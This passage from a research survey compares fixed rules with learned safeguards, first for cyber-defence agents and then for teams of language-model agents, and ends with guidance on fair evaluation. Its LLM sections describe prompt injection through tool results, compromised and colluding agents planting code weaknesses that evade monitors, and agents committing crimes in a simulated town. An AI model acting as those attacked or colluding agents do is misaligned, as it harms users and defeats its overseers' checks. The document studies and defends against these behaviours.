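Companies already automate part of their response to intrusions with playbooks, which are fixed sets of instructions. When a known sign of an attack is detected, a playbook can isolate a machine or reinstall its software without waiting for a person. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and the surveys they cite describe such defenders as still at the research stage.

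A company cannot train a policy against live intrusions on a working network, so nearly all the evidence for learned defenders comes from simulators and small test networks. Hand-written playbooks need no such training, and staff can read them before switching them on. Companies widely use them for these practical reasons, so their popularity does not show that they stop more attacks than a learned policy would.

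Playbooks can also fail as Silva's simple rule did, since most alerts in real security centres are noise and every response has a downside. Requiring a second piece of evidence before reinstalling a machine, as PUNCH Cyber's program did, would reduce unnecessary downtime but give a real attacker more time to spread.

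## Fixed and learned safeguards for teams of language-model agents

Language models now control software agents, often in teams, that book travel, edit code and answer customers. A written policy can reliably block the actions it names, but a badly chosen one can block much of the agents' useful work. Training can make the agents harder to attack, but without a guarantee. The main studies of the two approaches used different models, tasks and attacks, so they do not show which is safer.

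### Tool calls instead of moves

A language-model agent acts by sending messages and making tool calls, which are requests to run a program with particular arguments, such as booking an economy flight from Toronto to Chicago. The arguments can be any text, so nobody can list every possible action, whereas the robot at the warehouse crossing has just two. Whether a call is acceptable may also depend on earlier calls. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company manual that requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights of less than 500 km, and allows business class only for urgent trips when economy is full.

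Designers also lack the complete model of the environment that synthesised shields need. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rules can still cover irreversible tool calls and permission boundaries, because designers can specify these in advance. Rules cannot generally catch a wrong answer that an agent gives confidently, because a program cannot check whether the reasoning is correct.

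Instead of relying on a model of the environment, a safeguard can have a language model predict the consequences of each action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In digital workflows, blocking actions with predicted risks raised the safety score of all four, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for one model but fell for the other three. With the checks, the models also processed about six times as much text in the workflows and three times as much in the household tasks.

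Anand and colleagues model only what the manual covers. A language model translates the manual into temporal logic, and an algorithm turns the result into a game in which the environment chooses what each tool returns. The shield then blocks tool calls that would make it impossible to comply with the manual later, and suggests a permitted next step. In a banking benchmark, the share of tasks that a Qwen3 agent completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 37% to 80%. But nothing guarantees that the translation is correct, and a language model still has to interpret free text while the shield runs.

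### Checking a tool call against a written policy

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which enforces a policy without predicting what happens next. Suppose an agent has read a document from an outside supplier and a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. FORGE handles the email in four steps:

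1. **Intercept the call.** Code wrapped around the agent's tools pauses the email before it leaves.
2. **Trace its origins.** FORGE keeps a graph of all messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to later events that may depend on it. Following the arrows back from the email leads to both the document and the file.
3. **Apply the policy.** The policy consists of if-then rules in a language called Datalog. The labels "untrusted" and "sensitive" pass along the arrows, so the email carries both. One rule denies any action that sends information outside, depends on untrusted input and carries sensitive data.
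4. **Allow or block.** A denial overrides any permission. FORGE blocks the email and returns an explanation, so the agent can try something else.

The graph also covers messages between agents, so a rule can take account of information that a teammate passed on.

If FORGE intercepts every relevant action and the facts it records are accurate, it guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, whichever language model proposed it. This guarantee is narrower than that of a synthesised shield because FORGE checks only whether the policy forbids the current action. A synthesised shield also keeps the system out of states where a violation has become unavoidable.

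FORGE cannot supply a condition that the policy's author forgets. A language model can translate ordinary instructions into Datalog, but it may omit or misstate a requirement. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend checking that each requirement has a rule and that each rule is based on a requirement. Before anyone uses the policy, software can also search it for contradictions and redundant rules.

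### The same mechanism with different policies

Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks in which some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. A GPT-4o agent attempted 97 ordinary tasks and 949 tasks with an attack, five times each. The system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results in all four configurations below.

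| Safeguard | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The information-flow policy blocks consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted content. The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The agent completed almost twice as many tasks under the provenance policy as under the information-flow policy, with nearly the same attack success. Much of the performance lost under the information-flow policy therefore came from its particular rule rather than from enforcement. The tool filter, in which a language model chooses the permitted tools for each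 request, preserved more performance than the provenance policy but allowed over three times as many successful attacks.

In customer-service tasks, FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) suggests that blocking forbidden changes to a customer's record helps because such a change can itself make the task fail. The safety rule and the task therefore partly overlap, as in the railway benchmark, where a deadlock counted as a violation. The paper found that such checks help only when a program can tell from the system's state whether an action breaks the rule, the tool would otherwise permit the violation, and the violation comes up in the tasks.

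Task success also depends on what the agent is told when a call is refused. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested another formal policy on the same benchmark and did not run any of the 1,702 calls that the policy blocked. Task success was 72.7% without the safeguard, 70.9% when it explained its refusals and 68.9% when it only refused. Chance could explain the first drop but probably not the second.

FORGE also worked for a team of five agents that searched a US database of drug labels for evidence that certain drugs cause particular health outcomes. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 database requests that lacked the required approval. With FORGE they made none. The team reached the correct answer in every trial, with or without FORGE. FORGE raised the average cost by about a fifth because agents had to request approval and try again.

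### Who runs the central check

A team's agents may belong to organisations that do not trust each other. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied this in a simulated town where agents could steal from or attack one another. Under strict fixed rules, the system refused 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs, and none succeeded. In other runs, agents could report crimes after the fact and the system punished offenders. In one study, the punished agent committed another crime within about an hour of game time after half of the punishments. The agents were not retrained after a punishment, so this is not evidence against penalties in reinforcement learning.

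Hyland-Wood and colleagues then divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the central check. When that organisation cheated, its agents committed 71 crimes. The same cheating led to no crimes in ten runs when every organisation checked a shared record for itself. A central shield therefore needs a trustworthy operator as well as fast communication. These results come from a single family of models, and one agent, whose instructions encouraged crime, committed most of the offences. The researchers also helped design the system they tested, although they published their study plans in advance.

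### Training attackers and defenders together

An external guard adds cost, and the whole team loses its protection if the guard fails. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvEvo-MARL*, try to avoid this by training the working agents to resist attacks. They first teach attacking agents from about 4,000 examples. Attackers and defenders then learn together by reinforcement learning, so the attacks change as the defenders improve. The defenders' reward is

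reward = α × safety + β × task + γ × format.

The safety score is 1 for a safe response and −1 for an unsafe one, and the task score is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The format term rewards a prescribed layout. Attackers receive more reward when the safety score is low. Each agent's update depends on how its reward compares with the average for its own side, which made training more stable.

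In the first half of training, the safety weight α is 1 and the correctness weight β is 0.5, and the two values then swap. Leaving format aside, a safe but wrong answer first earns 0.5 and later −0.5, while an unsafe but correct answer first earns −0.5 and later 0.5. Correctness can therefore offset a lack of safety, as it can under a fixed penalty, and the method sets no limit on harm.

Pan and colleagues compared their method with untrained agents, agents that check their own inputs, and a team with one external guard that monitors and corrects all messages. Each team had three agents, arranged in a chain, in a tree or with every agent connected to every other. The attacks targeted an agent, the messages between agents or the user's instructions. For each arrangement, the table shows the average of the published attack success rates over seven tests of models with 7 billion parameters.

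| Team | Chain | Tree | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.5% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Self-checking | 13.2% | 22.7% | 22.1% |
| External guard | 4.8% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| AdvEvo-MARL | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.3% |

The trained team had a lower attack success rate than the guarded team in 19 of the 21 tests, tied in one and did worse in one. However, either method achieved most of the improvement over untrained agents, and some differences between the two are tiny. In the mathematics tests, one successful attack changes the rate by 1.7 points. No team in the comparison had both safeguards.

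Some agents behaved unsafely even when the team's final answer was safe. In one test of the fully connected team, attacks on messages succeeded 3.3% of the time, but on average 45.2% of the trained agents behaved unsafely at some point. With the external guard, the figures were 5.0% and 47.8%. The team often prevented harm, but that is a weaker result than each agent learning to be safe.

Task scores changed little. The 3-billion-parameter models lost at most 3 points of accuracy, while the larger models improved on all the task benchmarks. Training also rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, so the improvement may come from that practice rather than from learning to resist attacks.

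A learned safeguard can also sit outside the agents. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trained a guard to check tool calls against a written policy. Attacks succeeded about 8% of the time with this guard, a reduction of 40% to 44% compared with a working agent that had the policy in its instructions and enforced it itself. The guards in that study differed in how many harmless requests they rejected, so a lower attack success rate may partly come from blocking more requests overall.

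### Four defences on the same tasks

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, compared four defences that need no additional training:

- A *security prompt* warns the agents about attacks.
- A *monitor* is a language model that scores each action separately and blocks suspicious ones.
- A *guardian* does the same but also sees the agent's history.
- A *dual-model* design has one model summarise untrusted content for another model that can use tools.

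In one experiment, teams of GPT-5.4 agents worked on fixing several faults in the same software project. In runs with an attack, either one agent was compromised (controlled by an attacker) or two agents colluded to introduce a weakness. Each figure comes from 50 runs, with its 95% interval in brackets. Task completion is the share of faults fixed in runs without an attack.

| Defence | Attack success, one compromised agent | Attack success, collusion | Task completion |
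|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% (58–83) | 30% (19–44) | 55.5% (47–64) |
| Security prompt | 64% (50–76) | 40% (28–54) | 62.5% (55–70) |
| Monitor | 12% (6–24) | 30% (19–44) | 52.0% (44–60) |
| Guardian | 12% (6–24) | 34% (22–48) | 57.5% (49–66) |
| Dual-model | 48% (35–62) | 24% (14–37) | 46.5% (37–56) |

The monitor and the guardian each reduced the compromised agent's success by 60 points (46 to 74), but no defence measurably reduced collusion. Hagag and colleagues compared the same tasks with and without the dual-model design and found that it reduced task completion by 9.2 points (4.5 to 14.0). No other defence clearly reduced task completion.

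The ranking of the defences changed on other tasks, and none was best in every scenario. When users asked Qwen3 agents to do harmful things in a web browser, attack success was 36% (27–46) without a defence and between 7% and 10% with each of the four. The security prompt, which had done little against a compromised agent, had the lowest rate at 7% (3–14), though the intervals overlap too much to rank the defences. For requests to write malware, success was 11.2% (7–17) without a defence and 8.8% (5–14) with the dual-model design, while the other three defences cut it to zero (0–2).

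Choosing the monitor's threshold is similar to choosing a shield's risk threshold. At the strictest setting tested, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents usually recovered by trying another approach. At the most lenient setting, false blocks fell from 27 to 3, while the compromised agent's success rate rose from 12% to 30%.

Attack success also depended on the model and team structure. Without a defence, it ranged in the browser test from 0% for a single Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent to 27% for a single Llama agent. For Qwen3, it rose from 17% to 36% when a coordinator divided the work among several agents. Hagag and colleagues used fixed attacks, which probably makes the defences look stronger than they would against an attacker who adapts.

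### What carries over to agents trained in simulators

Some lessons apply to both reinforcement-learning and language-model agents because they concern how a safeguard fits into a team. A blocked agent needs a useful alternative, as in the example of the two robots that keep proposing to go. Checking agents one at a time can miss harm caused by their joint action, as with separate shields for two cars at a junction.

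The safety figures from these experiments do not transfer to multi-agent reinforcement learning. FORGE and the defences in ORBIT protect already-trained models, so the experiments do not measure violations during training or how a safeguard affects learning. The violations in them mostly come from deliberate attacks, whereas a robot learning in a simulator mainly causes harm through its own exploration. Hagag and colleagues note that guarantees for older multi-agent systems may not hold for language models, because those guarantees often assume messages with fixed meanings.

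AdvEvo-MARL is closer to the earlier experiments because its agents learn together by reinforcement. But each action is an entire written response, and deciding whether it is harmful takes judgement, unlike detecting a collision on a grid. Its attack success rates also cannot be compared with FORGE's, because AdvEvo-MARL counts harmful answers and FORGE mainly counts harmful tool calls. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends joint training of attackers and defenders to tool calls, which would allow a closer comparison with a written policy, but it trains a single defending agent rather than a team.

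## What audits show about comparing rules with learned policies fairly

A defender's score in CAGE Challenge 4 can change by 100 points or more without any change in its policy. Rice and colleagues showed this in November 2026 by auditing the simulator, two learned defenders and five published tables of results. One of the problems they found is large enough to reverse the ranking of a hand-written rule and learned policies. Other studies gave one side better information or more tuning. A fair test has to avoid these problems and include enough episodes and training runs to tell a real difference from chance.

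### Orders to busy agents

If a program sends a new action to an agent that is still busy with an earlier one, the simulator drops the new action without reporting an error. It still deducts the usual one point for each dropped Restore. Under the challenge's instructions, agents should wait, and its maintainers say dropping these actions is intended. But the standard observation does not show whether an agent is busy, so a program that relies on it has to do its own timekeeping.

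The learned defenders KEEP and H-MARL Expert both have extra code that checks whether an agent is busy. Rice and colleagues switched this check off, left the policies unchanged and ran 100 episodes with each.

| Defender | Score with check | Score without check | Restores sent to busy agents per episode, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.3 | −286.9 | 102.6 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.4 | −282.4 | 146.0 |

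H-MARL Expert's agents carried out the same actions with and without the check in all 100 episodes, so its entire 146-point loss came from penalties for Restores that never happened. KEEP's loss also matched its extra penalties, within the margin of error. Without their checks, the two defenders would be less than 5 points apart.

The penalty for each Restore affects scores even when the checks are on. KEEP sends about 77 Restores per episode and H-MARL Expert about 37, and this difference accounts for 40 of the 51 points between their scores. A flat penalty for taking a machine offline is reasonable, so restoring less often may be a real strength of H-MARL Expert. But someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that H-MARL Expert was much better at keeping the attacker out.

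Silva's simple rule scored 1,332 points lower than a defender that did nothing, and the penalty for Restore actions explains little of that gap. The rule requested 116 Restores per episode, so the penalty can account for at most 116 of those points.

### A ranking that reversed

Rice and colleagues also tested a scripted supervisor alongside each defender. It read from the simulator which machines the attacker actually controlled and ordered agents to restore them, waiting at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent. For the first month of the study, the supervisor sent orders even when agents were busy. Against the more destructive attacker described earlier, KEEP's agents carried out 60.5% of the orders and H-MARL Expert's carried out 35.8%, because H-MARL Expert's agents were busy more often. When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, both teams carried out about 99%.

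They ran the same test with R2, a hand-written defender that analyses a machine after one alert and restores it after a second alert, or as soon as the analysis confirms a malicious file. The scores below are averages over 100 episodes.

| Defender, with the same supervisor | Orders sent at any time | Orders sent only to free agents |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP (learned) | −663 | −491 |
| H-MARL Expert (learned) | −744 | −428 |
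| R2 (hand-written) | −950 | −373 |

R2 went from last place to first. In the first column, it also sent its own actions to busy agents, while the learned defenders kept their checks. In the second column, all three waited. R2's gap to each learned defender is more than twice its standard error in both columns, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. But the supervisor's perfect information helped all three defenders, so these scores do not show how well R2 would do alone.

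The same problem made decoys look harmful. A version of the hand-written defender that also set up decoys scored 244 points below R2 when orders went out at any time, but only 41 points below when both defenders waited for their agents to be free. Setting up decoys kept agents busy, so the simulator dropped more of their other actions. A shield that corrects actions could fail in the same way if it sends corrections to busy agents.

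### Better aim and a lower score

Against the standard attacker, 45.6% of KEEP's Restores hit a compromised machine. Rice and colleagues then let the supervisor order a Restore whenever an agent had a compromised machine, with no minimum gap between orders. That share rose to 65.2%, but the score fell from −187 to −520. The share stayed below 100% because KEEP still chose the action whenever the supervisor had nothing to restore.

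The supervisor sent about 402 orders per episode, but only about 74 took effect. When it waited for agents to be free before sending orders, the team carried out exactly the same actions in every episode and scored −193. Its earlier score was 327 points lower because of penalties for Restores that the simulator dropped. Even without those penalties, the better-aimed team did not measurably outperform KEEP. It gained about 31 points by recovering more machines but lost 37 more to penalties because it restored more often.

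Precision also depends on what counts as a correct Restore. KEEP's precision is 45.6% if the attacker must control the machine, but 71.6% if the machine only needs to have appeared in an alert since its last recovery. One published table lists KEEP at 61% and a newer defender at 71% without defining a correct Restore. That 10-point gap is smaller than the 26-point gap between KEEP's precision under the two definitions.

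### How much of a score is chance

KEEP chooses its actions at random according to probabilities it has learned. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate the network but not those behind the policy's choices, so the same policy gets a different score each time. Rice and colleagues repeated the same 100 episodes with four sets of random choices. Scores for the same episode had a standard deviation of 59.4 points, while differences in difficulty between episodes had a standard deviation of 21.0. The total variance is the sum of the squares:

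59.4² + 21.0² ≈ 3,970.

The policy's own choices account for 89% of the variance in episode scores, with a 95% interval from 72% to nearly 100%. A single episode's score has a standard deviation of √3,970, or 63 points, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 63 ÷ √100, or 6.3 points.

The first two entries in the competition finished 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the standard error of the difference is

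√(6.3² + 6.3²) ≈ 8.9 points.

The 95% interval for the gap is 4.65 ± 1.96 × 8.9, or −13 to 22, so the runner-up could easily be the better defender. The winner's scores may vary less than KEEP's, since their published spread is 35 points, but the interval would include zero even if both entries had that standard deviation. If both varied as much as KEEP, each would need about 1,400 episodes for the interval around a 4.65-point gap to exclude zero, and about 2,900 for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. By contrast, the 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is nearly six standard errors.

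Running more episodes gives a more precise score for one trained policy, but does not show how much scores vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its published code. The three policies scored −317, −219 and −190, while the policy released by KEEP's developers scored −191. A team that trained only once could have gotten the −317 policy and concluded that the method was far worse than it is.

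*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies that applied deep reinforcement learning to security and found that two thirds did not adequately examine variation between training runs. It recommends at least five runs, and 20 or more for stronger claims. It leaves out multi-agent studies, but the results for KEEP show the same problem in a team of agents.

#### What zero violations can establish

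Suppose a policy breaks a safety rule in a share *p* of episodes. If episodes are independent, the chance of no violations in 100 episodes is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. This chance is 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.03.

A test of 100 episodes without a violation is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation. Silva's constrained defender exceeded its downtime budget twice in 600 episodes. By the same reasoning, its true rate could be as high as about 1%, and Silva notes that the result is not a formal guarantee.

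These limits apply only to the policies and conditions that researchers tested. To judge a training method, they also need to count training runs. If three runs all produce acceptable policies, up to 63% of future runs could still produce an unacceptable one, because at that rate three runs would all succeed about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05). With 20 successful runs, the limit falls to 14%.

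### What both sides need

In *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wiebe, Al Mallah and Li (2023) had hand-written and learned defenders protect a simulated network of nine machines, but the hand-written defender had better information than the learners had. It used parts of the simulator's true state, including an exact signal whenever the attacker started a malicious process. The learners received only indicators of scans, exploits and malicious sessions.

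The hand-written defender still lost to both kinds of learned team. It scored −66, compared with their −26 and −23, when the attacker aimed to steal information, and −23, compared with −16 and −18, when the attacker aimed to disrupt services. The learners' disadvantage makes their win over this particular rule more convincing, but a better rule with the same information might have won. This one needed two turns to find and restore a machine, so an attacker that kept moving could stay ahead of it.

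Giving both sides the same observations removes this problem. PUNCH Cyber gave its learner the analysis results that its rules used. McFadden and colleagues recommend equal information and capabilities for the same reason. They also show that the description of a task can affect results. An agent that searched websites for security flaws found 75% of them with the original description of its situation and 85% with one that distinguished more cases. The intervals overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

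Both sides also need the same action masks. Rice and colleagues point to HC-MARL, a learned defender that scored −146 with a mask based on signs of compromise and −389 without it. The mask accounted for its entire lead over the other defenders in the same table. A fixed mask is a hand-written rule, so learning alone does not explain the result. The busy check works in a similar way, and the reversal in R2's ranking shows that giving the check only to the learned defenders can change the ranking.

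#### Tuning and training time

A learned policy has settings such as its learning rate, and a rule has settings such as the number of alerts that trigger a Restore. Wiebe and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for their learners, with three training runs for each. They tested several actions for the hand-written defender before choosing Restore, but they do not describe a similar search over its settings.

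*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) compares learned policies with hand-designed rules that respond to the same information the learners observe. The researchers fixed three sets of parameters for the rules before any run, which prevented them from picking a convenient setting after seeing the results. But because they did not tune the rules, the comparison cannot show how well a tuned rule would do.

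*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends tuning a baseline with at least as much care and computing time as the new method, and stating the budget. Its example allows 30 trial runs across three traffic scenarios, then a final test on five sets of traffic not used for tuning. Researchers could give rules and learners the same number of trial runs. The programmer's working time is harder to match, because writing a good rule and designing a good reward take different kinds of effort.

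Training time can also change which policy scores higher. Rice and colleagues trained four pairs of KEEP policies, one of each pair with the busy check and one without. After 100 updates, the policy trained without the check was ahead in all four pairs, by an average of 1,213 points. From 200 updates on, it was behind in all four, and by 400 updates the average gap was 250 points. The researchers tested all the policies with the check on, so these differences reflect what the policies had learned.

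#### Attackers and rules for the final test

A final test should include attackers that nobody used to train the policies or adjust the rules. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders against two scripted attackers, one that headed straight for the most important server and one that tried to take over the whole network on the way.

| Trained against | Score against the direct attacker | Score against the wandering attacker |
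|---|---|---|
| Direct attacker | −19 | −104 |
| Wandering attacker | −79 | −61 |
| Both | −40 | −79 |

Training against both attackers avoided the worst results, but the resulting defender did worse against each attacker than a defender trained only against that attacker. Smaller changes, such as a different move order, can also lower scores. A defender trained to move first scored −17 when it did so and −73 when the attacker moved first.

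H-MARL Expert's losses grew about sixfold against the more destructive attacker that Rice and colleagues designed. Singh and colleagues conclude that their hierarchical method, which includes H-MARL Expert, generalises across different attackers, but good results against several attackers do not guarantee good results against a new one. Hand-written rules also need testing against new attackers, because their designers may have adjusted them to a familiar one.

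The wide range of scores among hand-written programs in CAGE 4 shows that the choice of rules matters as much as the choice of attackers. A useful comparison includes doing nothing, a simple rule and the best rule available. Rice and colleagues note that KEEP and H-MARL Expert became the standard baselines because other researchers can run them, even though better-scoring defenders exist. They write that no code was released for any of the four hand-written programs that beat KEEP in the competition. However, PUNCH Cyber's third-placed program is public, so future studies can include at least one strong rule.

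### Testing every combination

Equal conditions make a comparison fair, but they do not show which safety measure caused a difference. Silva, for example, tested constrained training only in combination with a fixed fallback. A *crossed design* would separate their effects by testing each kind of policy with and without each safety measure.

A fair comparison would include four kinds of policy: random, hand-written, trained on reward alone, and trained with a constraint. Random and hand-written policies do not learn, so each needs only two tests, one with the shield and one without. Each kind of learned policy needs four, because the shield can be on or off during both training and testing. This gives 12 combinations, but researchers need only four kinds of training run, since they can test each trained policy with and without the shield.

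| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| What does the shield achieve by itself? | A random policy with and without the shield |
| What does learning add under the shield? | A policy trained with the shield and a random policy, both tested with it |
| Does the hand-written or the learned policy make better decisions? | The two policies without the shield, then both with it |
| Does adding the shield help a finished policy? | A policy trained without the shield, tested with and without it |
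| Does it help to have the shield on during training? | Policies trained with and without the shield, both tested with it |
| Does training under the shield leave a policy dependent on it? | Policies trained with and without the shield, both tested without it |
| What does constrained training achieve by itself? | A constrained policy and a reward-trained policy, neither ever shielded |
| Do constrained training and the shield prevent the same violations? | The effect of constrained training without the shield and its effect with the shield |

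Testing constrained training and the shield separately, as well as together, can prevent a serious misreading of their effects. Suppose a reward-trained policy breaks a safety rule in 40 of 100 episodes. Constrained training alone reduces this to 10, the shield alone to 4, and the two together to 3. Constrained training therefore reduces the number of episodes with violations by 30 without the shield, but by only one with it. A study that tested only the original policy and the combination would report a reduction of 37 episodes, without showing that the shield alone could achieve 36 of that reduction.

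If a shield has a valid proof and a correct model, every shielded combination will have no violations. The useful comparisons are then of return and how often the shield intervenes. Violations during training still need a separate count.

Earlier experiments have used parts of this design. The Snake experiment by Könighofer and colleagues trained policies with and without a shield and tested each in both conditions, and Yang and Yoshida's grid experiments included random policies under a shield. The full design takes more computing time. Its four kinds of training need 20 runs in total at five runs each, or 80 at 20 runs each. Retraining KEEP takes days of computing time per run, so researchers may have to start with the combinations that answer their main question.

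A shield that only records what it would have done is a useful control. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a similar control for rules extracted from an agent's own behaviour. The researchers trained the agent in three ways from the same random seeds: normally, with a program that recorded rules without acting on them, and with rules that restricted its actions. The policy trained with the recording program was byte-for-byte identical to the one from normal training, so recording had not affected the learning. In a test of shields, the same method would show how many of an unshielded team's actions the shield would have blocked.

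### What to report

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know how the researchers produced each score. Rice and colleagues checked the competition's leaderboard and the tables in four papers from 2026, and none gave all the details needed to compare its scores. One table set a team of seven defending agents beside results for teams of five. Another used the ± sign for the spread between three long runs, while other papers use it for the much larger spread between single episodes. Their checklist has five items:

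- **The policy.** Identify the exact saved policy and code version, and state whether it is the released policy or a retrained one.
- **Sampling and spread.** Give the random seeds, the number of episodes and the meaning of any ± figure. State whether the policy samples its actions or always takes the most probable one. KEEP scored −187 when it sampled and −552 when it did not.
- **Scoring and scenario.** Define what earns or loses points and which version of the task the agents faced. For precision, define a correct action.
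- **The attacker.** Name it, and limit any conclusion to the attackers in the test.
- **Action counts.** State whether they include every action sent or only those carried out. For CAGE 4, give both numbers for Restores.

When a comparison involves a shield, researchers should also report whether it was on during training, testing or both, how often it changed an action, and how many violations occurred in each phase. They should list the information, action masks and tuning budget each side had, and publish the hand-written rules along with the trained policies. Otherwise, other researchers cannot check whether a learned policy beat a strong rule or a weak one.
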